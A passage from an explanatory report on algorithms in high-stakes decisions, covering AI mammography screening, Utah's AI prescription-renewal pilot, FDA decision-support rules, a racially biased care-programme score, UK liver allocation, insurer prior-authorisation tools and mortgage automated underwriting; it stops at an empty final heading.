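Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and hardly any more women had a false positive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that false positives cause anxiety and can lead to unnecessary invasive procedures.

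The result for interval cancers is less clear. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything up to 20% higher as "non-inferior", so the trial met its goal but didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. AI probably found some of the other 65 earlier than the next screening would have. Others might never have caused harm, and those women may have had needless surgery. The types of cancer are fairly encouraging, since most of the additional ones were small invasive cancers and the least aggressive kind of early cancer did not increase. Comparing the two groups at their next screening would help settle the question, because the AI group should have fewer cancers then if AI is mainly finding them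 earlier.

Overdiagnosis would also inflate the sensitivity figures. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises it even though the woman gains nothing.

Only one radiologist reads a mammogram that scores 9, and if that radiologist misses a cancer, nobody else looks unless asked for a second opinion. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* suggests how often this might matter. In a study of past Norwegian screenings, version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. The other 13% would have had only one reader under MASAI's rules. With version 2.1, that share would have been 6.5%. A software update can therefore change which women get a second reader, even if the threshold stays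 at 10.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial doesn't show that software can replace radiologists. It also tested the triage, the marks and the instruction to call back the riskiest 1% together, so we can't tell which of them accounts for the additional cancers found. A hospital that adopted only the part that saves work might not find more cancers.

### Language models and the Utah pilot

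Language models can help with open-ended reasoning, where a doctor has to turn a patient's story and records into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, distinguishes this from flagging something in an image. For images, the review finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both supported by randomised trials.

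Open-ended advice is harder to test because there is often no equivalent of the Wisconsin readers to settle who was right. Developers can instead measure how often a model agrees with doctors. Doctronic, which makes a medical language model, did this with telehealth cases in July 2025. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the model reached the same diagnosis as the clinician in four out of five cases, and its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99%. The second figure can be higher because different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment. But agreement isn't the same as accuracy, since a model that corrected clinicians' mistakes would score lower than one that repeated them.

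The study helped persuade Utah to let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time.

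Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah began in January 2026 with an advisory system that is supposed to decide on its own later. Doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. After that, it can renew prescriptions without them, though it still has to escalate some cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing the output when the results of the first five months came out in May. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-founder and co-CEO, said that "the AI is still doing all the work".

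During those months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals and the doctors would reject about 65 of them. If the AI had acted alone, those 65 patients would have got drugs that a doctor thought they shouldn't have, at least without further checks. Some of the rejections may have been overcautious. But the doctors work with Doctronic and were reviewing its recommendations, so they may also have approved some renewals that an independent doctor would have refused. Utah's AI office has started its own review.

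Wrongly renewing a prescription could harm someone whose kidneys no longer tolerate the drug, and wrongly refusing one could leave someone without blood pressure tablets. A review of 250 patients may miss rare but serious mistakes. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12 in 1,000 patients.

The AI's access to medical records also matters, because a recent kidney test might be in a record it can't open. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make access to patients' health records a condition of the pilot, and compares this with the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, because many doctors probably renew prescriptions without much checking, but a doctor who knows the patient may remember something that isn't in the request.

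Utah's own medical licensing officials said the pilot blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

### When the FDA regulates decision support

A US law from 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

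1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and isn't meant to replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

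The FDA's own examples show how small changes can move a product across the line.

| Software | Treatment by the FDA |
|---|---|
| Suggests an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Regulated |
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
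| Predicts them for the next 24 hours | Regulated |
| Marks suspicious areas on a mammogram | Regulated |
| Gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals | Regulated |

In the first and third rows, the software gives a single recommendation or prediction instead of a list of options, so it doesn't strictly meet the third condition. The FDA says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Frier Levitt considers this one of the notable changes in the 2026 guidance.

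The FDA's line between devices and other software differs from the line between determinative and advisory systems. IDx-DR diagnoses without a doctor and mammography software advises one, but both are devices because they analyse images. For products that don't analyse images or signals, the fourth condition resembles the test for meaningful human review. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation. It also cites automation bias.

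Once Utah's doctors stop reviewing renewals, Doctronic's AI couldn't meet the fourth condition either, because no professional would be there to review anything. Utah's promise not to enforce its own conduct laws doesn't change the federal test.

Language models that advise doctors are harder to classify. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, and by showing the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and noting any that are missing. A language model can easily produce reasons for a diagnosis, but they may not be the reasons it reached that diagnosis. A doctor could check that each statement is true and still not know what the recommendation was based on.

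The exemption also depends on what the developer intends the software to do, but the hospital determines how well doctors can review its output. A hospital could buy software that provides clear explanations and then give its doctors so many patients that nobody reads them. The software would still be exempt, and the hospital would have to check for itself whether its doctors were catching the software's mistakes.

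## Access to treatment: transplants, care programmes and insurance

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use a risk score to decide whom to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, where it was used to make decisions at one threshold and to advise at another.

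### A care programme with two thresholds

The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their family doctors, who got information about them and considered whether the programme would help. Nobody asked doctors about patients below the 55th percentile, so a low score came close to ruling them out of the programme.

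Even in the automatic part of the process, a high score did not guarantee a place. About 3% of patients scored above the higher threshold, but the hospital enrolled only 1.3% of its sample, so more than half of those patients can't have got a place. Doctors' responses and eligibility rules largely determined who did.

The score used the previous year's insurance claims to predict each patient's costs for the next year. It didn't use race. The hospital wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, and cost seemed a reasonable substitute for need because sicker people usually cost more.

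Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees a specialist every few months, while the other skips appointments because they can't get time off work. The first will probably cost more and get a higher score, although the second may need the programme more. On average, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and childcare, as well as discrimination and lower trust in doctors.

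| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Average number of chronic illnesses, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for cost among both Black and white patients, so a hospital that checked it only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to reach the same threshold.

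### Before and after the correction

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital achieved this, and it would be hard to achieve with a real score, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses instead of predictions.

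The researchers also trained three new scores on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted.

| The score predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

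Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also made the score worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried an index that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

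### How much the doctors repaired

Doctors could have corrected for the score's errors by choosing the sickest of the patients referred to them. The researchers compared the patients the hospital enrolled with those who would have been enrolled under three simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| How the hospital fills the places | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
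|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted illness, ignoring the cost score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The doctors closed 0.9 of the 8.6 percentage points between the second and third rows, or about a tenth of the gap, and even that could be chance. The people enrolled were also no sicker than a random draw would have produced. Doctors may have had good reasons that the data don't show, such as knowing who would take part. But a doctor who considers one patient at a time can hardly notice that the score is too low for thousands of Black patients, and she gets no prompt about those ranked below the 55th percentile.

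### Who gets a liver

The UK's liver scheme gives an algorithm more control over the order of patients. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that before 2018 livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient mainly by need. Now most livers from donors who are brain-stem dead go to a named patient on a national list. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to centres, which choose the patient.

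NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the procedure. These are the main steps for an adult donor.

1. Super-urgent patients come first, followed by some smaller groups, such as children with a rare liver cancer and people who need a heart or lung as well. If the liver is suitable for splitting, children and small adults get an offer of part of it.
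2. If the liver is still available, the algorithm picks one of two lists at random. There is a 90% chance that it picks the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, and a 10% chance that it picks a list for less common conditions, which ranks people by waiting time.
3. On the larger list, it excludes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg, and applies rules about blood groups.
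4. For each remaining patient, it predicts survival without a transplant and survival with this particular liver. It uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood test results and tumour size, and 6 about the donor and the match.
5. It subtracts the first prediction from the second. The result is the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

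The patient's transplant centre then has 45 minutes to respond. The surgeon can refuse the liver, for example because it seems too risky for this patient. If she accepts it, she has to give it to the patient named in the offer, even if she thinks another patient on her ward is sicker. The algorithm therefore determines who is next in line, though the surgeon can veto each transplant.

Surgeons use that veto often. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers March 2018 to September 2025. In that time, the algorithm offered 4,419 livers through the route for chronic disease and cancer, and 2,389 of them went to a patient it had named on that route. One patient got 34 offers. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a transplant, and a patient with a cautious surgeon may wait longer than someone with the same score elsewhere.

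### Younger patients

The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are.

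One likely reason is that the score counts only the first five years of survival. Most people who get a new liver survive most of that period, so the score gives a 30-year-old little credit for the decades that follow. Two invented patients show the effect, with figures in years.

| | Aged 62 | Aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| With one, counting only the first five years | 4.4 | 4.6 |
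| Benefit over five years | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| With one, counting the whole of life | 14 | 34 |
| Benefit over the whole of life | 12.5 | 31.5 |

The scheme ranks the older patient first if it counts only the next five years, but the younger one first if it counts a whole lifetime. Neither count is obviously right. Predictions over 30 years are much less reliable than predictions over five, and a lifetime count could leave many people in their sixties to die on the list. But whoever chose five years was deciding how to weigh the old against the young, even if the choice looked technical.

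NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Some evidence supports it. After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, though a longer wait does less harm to patients who are less likely to die during it. Death rates evened out across ages, and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell.

The longer record is less impressive. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since it began, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%.

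A scheme can treat age groups equally on average and still make a transplant almost impossible for some patients, so equal death rates also don't refute the claim by Narayanan and colleagues. NHS Blood and Transplant could test this by running the scheme on a hypothetical 25-year-old with the worst plausible blood results and checking whether she ever reaches the top of the list.

NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the formula for the scheme's score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital. Between these changes, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*, criticised some of the scheme's results. Neither change seems to have been aimed at the age problem, and the policy in force from October 2025 still uses age. The scheme has had a formal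 review, and a report by NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) mentions support for any changes the review requires "to make sure that no patients are disadvantaged".

### Insurance denials

An insurer decides only whether to pay for treatment, but few people can pay for surgery or a nursing home themselves. US insurers often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before treating the patient. *Where prior authorization stands* (Becker's, 2026) gives denial rates for 2025 from KFF, a health policy research organisation. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's traditional Medicare programme for older and disabled people, denied 12% of requests. The rate was 14% in Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes, and 18% in the marketplaces where people buy their own insurance.

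These rates don't show what part algorithms played. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) explains that insurers only have to publish totals for all medical services combined, excluding prescription drugs. An insurer that denied 2% of scans and 40% of nursing home stays could publish the same overall denial rate as one that denied 12% of each.

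The first of two lawsuits over specific tools concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off payment for nursing care against the advice of patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead.

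The second tool, Cigna's PxDx, checks whether a test or procedure matches the patient's diagnosis on a list of approved combinations. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review comes after treatment. But a patient can still have to pay the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over PxDx proceed.

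Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true. If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, PxDx in practice decided those claims, whether or not it counts as AI, because nobody can read a medical file that quickly. Whether nH Predict only advised depends more on what happened inside the company. It would help to have records of how often staff approved a longer stay than the tool predicted, and of what happened to the staff who did.

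### What successful appeals show

The families suing UnitedHealth also allege that nH Predict has an error rate of about 90%, because more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. That reversal rate doesn't establish the error rate for all denials, since the families also say that only a tiny share of patients appeal.

Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole show how little can be inferred. KFF's earlier analysis of 2023 found that insurers denied 6.4% of requests. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. (The 12% figure for 2025 comes from different data, so the two rates don't show that denials doubled.) At the 2023 rates, 1,000 denials would turn out as follows.

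| Result | Denials |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 96 |
| Appealed and upheld | 21 |
| Never appealed | 883 |

Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from 9.6%, if the 883 denials that were not appealed were all correct, to 97.9%, if they were all wrong. The 82% success rate of appeals falls within that range, but nothing in the figures makes it a better estimate than 30%.

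This is another example of selective labels, since only the people who appeal find out whether the insurer would reverse its denial. Doctors may appeal mostly when they have a strong case, which would make appealed denials more likely to be wrong than the rest. But people who are very ill or have nobody to help them may let a bad denial stand. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable, because the doctor may have sent in a missing test result.

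Independent doctors could review a random sample of all denials, just as an underwriter could review a sample of the lender's confirmed files. From 500 denials, the insurer could estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points.

Even so, a success rate above 80% is a bad sign, because it means many patients had to wait and do extra paperwork for something the insurer later agreed to pay for.

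### Software that approves, clinicians who deny

Several states have responded with laws that apply mainly to denials, so insurers can still let software approve requests. This arrangement is appealing in any field where approval helps the person affected. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) summarises four laws from that year.

| State | In force | Rule for denials | What insurers must disclose |
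|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may deny for lack of medical necessity, after considering the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and their circumstances | The clinician's credentials, and the share of denials that AI aided |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | AI can't be the sole basis for a decision to deny, delay or downgrade | Written reasons, the criteria used and how to appeal |
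| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A clinical peer has to take part in the review first, and AI can't supersede their judgment | Nothing specific to AI |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | The reviewer has to use independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on a recommendation | Use of AI, to the state and on the insurer's website |

Iowa expressly allows AI to do the first review of a request, and Georgia allows it to take part in decisions. The restrictions in Washington and Utah cover only denials, so permission to approve requests automatically is mostly implied.

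Washington's rule would be the hardest to satisfy with a cursory sign-off. A clinician who spends 1.2 seconds on a file can't have considered all three things the law lists, so the insurer's own time stamps could prove a violation. In Iowa, an insurer might argue that AI was not the "sole" basis for a decision if a doctor glanced at the recommendation and agreed with it, much as a lender might argue under the GDPR. Iowa's rule does cover delay, though, which matters because an insurer could approve easy cases instantly and leave the others in a long queue.

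Washington's reporting rule could also mislead. Suppose two insurers each report that AI aided 60% of their denials. One might use it to find relevant pages in the patient's file, and the other to recommend the denial. The state would also need to ask what the AI did before it could use the share to decide which insurers to audit.

These laws generally won't help someone with Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans.

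### WISeR

The federal government has brought AI-assisted prior authorisation into traditional Medicare, which had used little prior authorisation, through a programme called WISeR. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) says that the programme will run in six states until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, has hired a technology company in each state to review requests for a limited set of services that it considers prone to waste. The agency has said that licensed clinicians will make any final decision to refuse payment.

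The programme took effect on 15 January 2026, and the only approval rates so far come from Texas. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and that the share rose to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest.

If physicians reviewed all 380 requests that failed the first stage, they reversed 58% of those decisions. That rate would be more informative than a success rate on appeal, because it wouldn't depend on who chose to appeal. It would mean that the first stage poorly predicted what physicians would approve, and that their review made a large difference. The final approval rate of 84% is lower than in many Medicare Advantage plans, where it often exceeds 90%. But CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so it may have wanted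 a lower rate. The figures cover only the first weeks in one state.

*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office (2026), reports longer waits in Washington, using hospital association data from 16 hospitals. Cantwell opposes the programme and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses to pay, so it would be better to have CMS's own figures. In June, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) published a letter asking CMS for data on waiting times, approvals and appeals in each state.

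The way CMS pays the companies is a more lasting concern. If a doctor doesn't request authorisation, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and may earn a fee if the review ends in a denial. CMS adjusts payments for quality and says it will penalise inappropriate denials. But it has to find them first, and appeals may not reveal many, because a doctor whose request fails can appeal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). Someone has to risk paying for that treatment, so a patient whose doctor won't take the risk gets neither treatment nor an appeal.

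WISeR's future is uncertain. In April CMS delayed two of the services, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the programme counts as a rule that Congress can vote to repeal. Democrats introduced resolutions to repeal it, but the president would also have to sign them.

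## Mortgages: automated underwriting and the loan officer

US mortgage lenders decide whom to lend to, but they sell most of their loans, and a loan that nobody will buy can tie up a lender's own money for 30 years. Loan buyers therefore constrain lenders' decisions, much as insurers can block a doctor's chosen treatment by refusing to pay for it.

The main buyers of mortgages are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under federal control. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans rather than buying them, mainly for people with small deposits and lower credit scores. All three provide automated underwriting systems, software that assesses an application before the lender decides. Fannie Mae's is Desktop Underwriter (DU), Freddie Mac's is Loan Product Advisor, and the FHA's is a scorecard called TOTAL. Lenders use DU the most.

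### One application

Suppose a couple wants to buy a $375,000 house. They have a $75,000 deposit and need to borrow the other $300,000 over 30 years at a fixed rate. (The couple is hypothetical, but the steps are the usual ones, as Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo describe in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024).)

1. A loan officer checks their credit scores, asks about their income and savings, and suggests a type of loan. If their scores are low, she may discourage them from applying.
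2. They apply formally, with payslips, tax returns and bank statements. The loan officer helps them with the form but doesn't make the final decision.
3. The lender enters their details into DU, which produces two findings: whether the risk is low enough, and whether the loan meets the programme's rules, such as the maximum loan size. "Approve/Eligible" means yes to both.
4. An underwriter in a separate department checks the documents, applies any extra rules of the lender's own, known as overlays, and decides.

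The underwriter can refuse a loan that DU approved, for example if the house turns out to be worth less than expected. She can also approve one that DU didn't, perhaps because the borrowers have a good explanation for an old missed payment.

Fannie Mae doesn't publish DU's formula, but its *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists factors that go into it.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
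| Past borrowing | Old accounts, paid on time | Recent late payments, bankruptcy |
| Credit cards | Low balances | Balances near the limit |
| Deposit | Large | Small |
| Savings left after the purchase | High | None |
| Debt payments compared with income | Low | High |
| Type of loan | Shorter, fixed rate | Longer, adjustable rate |
| Use of the property | The buyer's own home | An investment |

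In Desktop Underwriter (DU), Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system, a large deposit or high savings can make up for a weakness elsewhere in the application. DU ignores medical debts in collection. It also doesn't count credit checks by several mortgage lenders at around the same time as separate applications, so shopping around shouldn't hurt an applicant. DU can't use race or stand-ins for it, such as neighbourhood.

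If the couple rents, a year of rent payments can improve DU's assessment but not worsen it, and the same is true of a year of bank records. But if the rent isn't on their credit report, the lender has to order a 12-month report on their bank accounts for DU to consider the rent. If the lender doesn't order it, the couple could get a worse result than they would from another lender using the same software.

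### When the advice controls the sale

DU's recommendation is formally advisory. The underwriter has the whole file, and Fannie Mae doesn't forbid her to disagree. But suppose DU gives the couple "Refer with Caution", meaning the risk is too high. According to Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019), the lender should check the data, look for mistakes in the credit report and resubmit the application. If the result is the same, the lender can't sell the loan to Fannie Mae as a DU loan.

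The lender may still be able to sell the loan after manual underwriting, in which an underwriter assesses the risk herself, but this is harder.

| | DU approves | Manual underwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae's minimum credit score | None | 620 for a fixed rate, 640 for an adjustable one |
| Permitted credit scores | Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 | Classic FICO only |
| Waiver of some of the lender's promises about the loan | Yes | No |

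The minimum scores come from *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, a summary on the site Homebuyer.com. The waiver may matter more to the lender. A lender that sells a mortgage promises that the loan meets the buyer's rules, and may have to buy it back if it doesn't. DU's approval releases the lender from some of these promises. An underwriter who overrides a "Refer with Caution" therefore takes on extra work and puts her employer's money at risk, and she can avoid both by accepting it.

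If the lender doesn't offer manual underwriting, or won't keep the loan itself, DU has in practice decided the case. The couple can try elsewhere, but the next lender will probably use the same software. Nearly 90% of the ordinary 30-year applications that Bhutta and colleagues examined went through DU or one of the other two systems. Even among loans lenders kept on their own books, 77% had gone through an automated underwriting system.

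An approval from DU is much less decisive, because the underwriter can still refuse the loan and her employer loses little besides the business. Human review therefore matters more for approvals, which is nearly the reverse of the new insurance laws, which require a person to review denials. In Europe, a refusal like the couple's would raise the question from the SCHUFA ruling of whether the lender draws strongly on a score that another organization produced.

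The news organisation The Markup described a borrower whom a lender refused at the last moment. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, about 15 loan officers looked at the application and couldn't resolve the problem. One case doesn't show how common this is, but it shows that many people can review an application without any of them being able to change the outcome.

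### Changes to credit scores

Until November 2025, an applicant generally needed a credit score of at least 620 to qualify through Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU). Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025) announced that, for new applications from 16 November, DU would apply a minimum standard based on its own assessment of the borrower's credit history. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change. Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* (2025) reports that Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, called Fannie Mae's change a "big deal for consumers" but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting".

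The new standard could help someone with a score of 610 and an otherwise strong credit history. But applicants can't look up how far they are from meeting it, as they could with the old threshold.

Lenders and other buyers can also keep the old threshold as an overlay. Pennymac (2025), which buys loans from other lenders, dropped the minimum for most Fannie Mae loans but kept 620 for the refinancing programme RefiNow. A RefiNow applicant with a score of 610 could therefore satisfy DU, but her lender couldn't sell the loan to Pennymac.

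Since 9 September 2026, Fannie Mae has let any approved lender use VantageScore 4.0 credit scores instead of Classic FICO for loans that go through DU (*VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability*, 2026). The newer FICO 10T isn't eligible yet. The lender picks the model and must use the same one for everyone on the loan.

The FHA will accept all three models from 1 January 2027. Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027* (2026) explains that a lender can submit more than one score, but the lowest counts. The FHA requires a manual review for applicants who have high debts for their income and a score below 620. Suppose an applicant with high debts scores 634 under Classic FICO and 611 under VantageScore. She would need a manual review if the lender submitted both scores, but this rule would not require one if the lender submitted only Classic FICO.

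The FHA also applies this rule to its software's recommendation, so a "Refer" from any of the models sends the file to an underwriter. Requiring every model to agree should let fewer risky loans through automatically, but it will also send more people who would have repaid to manual review. How much that hurts them depends on whether the underwriter reconsiders the case.

### Racial gaps in denials

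Underwriters can override the software, which could let them correct its mistakes or discriminate. Bhutta and colleagues looked for discrimination in nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, using confidential government data that include credit scores and the software's recommendations. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants.

| What the comparison holds equal | Black–white gap in denials | Hispanic–white gap |
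|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 9 percentage points | 3.1 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| The recommendation, credit score, debts, deposit, income, lender and other factors | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If lenders had followed the software, the Black–white gap would still have been about 9 points. The software doesn't use race, but Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average, as well as lower incomes and more debt. Taking decisions away from underwriters would therefore have done almost nothing to close the overall gap.

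The unexplained gap of 2 points means that lenders refused about 20 more of every 1,000 Black applicants than of every 1,000 white applicants with the same recorded finances. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s put this figure at about 80. Lenders were more likely to refuse a minority applicant whom the software had approved, and to approve a white applicant whom it hadn't.

The researchers argue that at least part of this apparent discrimination comes from risk factors missing from their data, such as savings. They have two main pieces of evidence.

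Among applicants with the same recorded finances, the automated underwriting software was 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white ones. The software can't use race, so the difference must come from something in the application that the researchers couldn't see.

The other piece of evidence comes from comparing lenders. Suppose one lender requires six months of savings and another requires none. If Black applicants have less in savings on average, the strict lender will refuse a larger share of them even if it treats everyone alike, while the lenient lender will show no gap. The researchers measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with its white applicants. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps, with a correlation of 0.63 for Black applicants, and the most lenient lenders had gaps close to zero. In a smaller sample of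 48 lenders, the stricter ones also had fewer borrowers who fell behind on payments, so at least some of the extra rules seem to have reflected real risk.

The comparison doesn't rule out discrimination, though. A strict lender probably has more borderline cases, which give a biased underwriter more chances to treat people differently, so bias could produce the same pattern. And the software's recommendations showed almost no unexplained gap for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so missing financial data of the kind it considers can't explain much of the difference for them.

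Lenders often explained these refusals, especially of Hispanic and Asian applicants, by saying the application was incomplete or they couldn't verify something in it. These explanations could be true and still reflect unequal treatment, because loan officers are supposed to help people complete their applications. Bhutta and colleagues found survey evidence that minority borrowers got worse service, although the survey covered only people who got a mortgage.

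The study tests whether lenders treat applicants with the same finances differently. It can't show whether the factors lenders use are fair or necessary, or why people's finances differ. It also doesn't show whether overrides improve lending decisions. A lender could test that with a randomised trial, but the lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse.

### The dispute over missing credit data

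The Markup analyzed 2019 data and found that lenders were more likely to refuse people of color than white applicants with similar finances. Two bankers' associations replied that the public data lacked important information, but according to the *State of AI Ethics Report*, they didn't identify specific flaws in the analysis.

The associations seem to have been right that leaving out credit scores matters. When Bhutta and colleagues used only the kind of information available before 2018, which excluded credit scores, they could explain little of the gap in denials. When they added credit scores and other underwriting data, they could explain more than three-quarters of the Black–white gap. Without credit scores, it is easy to mistake differences in credit history for differences in treatment.

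But using credit scores this way assumes that they measure risk equally well for everyone. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) examines what happens when they don't. Someone who has borrowed little has a short credit record, which makes her risk harder to estimate. Lenders may then refuse careful borrowers along with risky ones, as the bank that looked only at the neighbourhood did. Comparing people with the same score would make these refusals look like the result of an ordinary difference in risk.

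Bhutta and colleagues cite research by Fuster and others which found that more sophisticated risk models could slightly reduce gaps in denials. A more flexible model can distinguish between safe and risky applicants whom a simpler one treats alike, so some people gain and others lose. But it can't make up for missing records, and predicting who would qualify doesn't show how lenders would use the model.

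### Interest rates at online and traditional lenders

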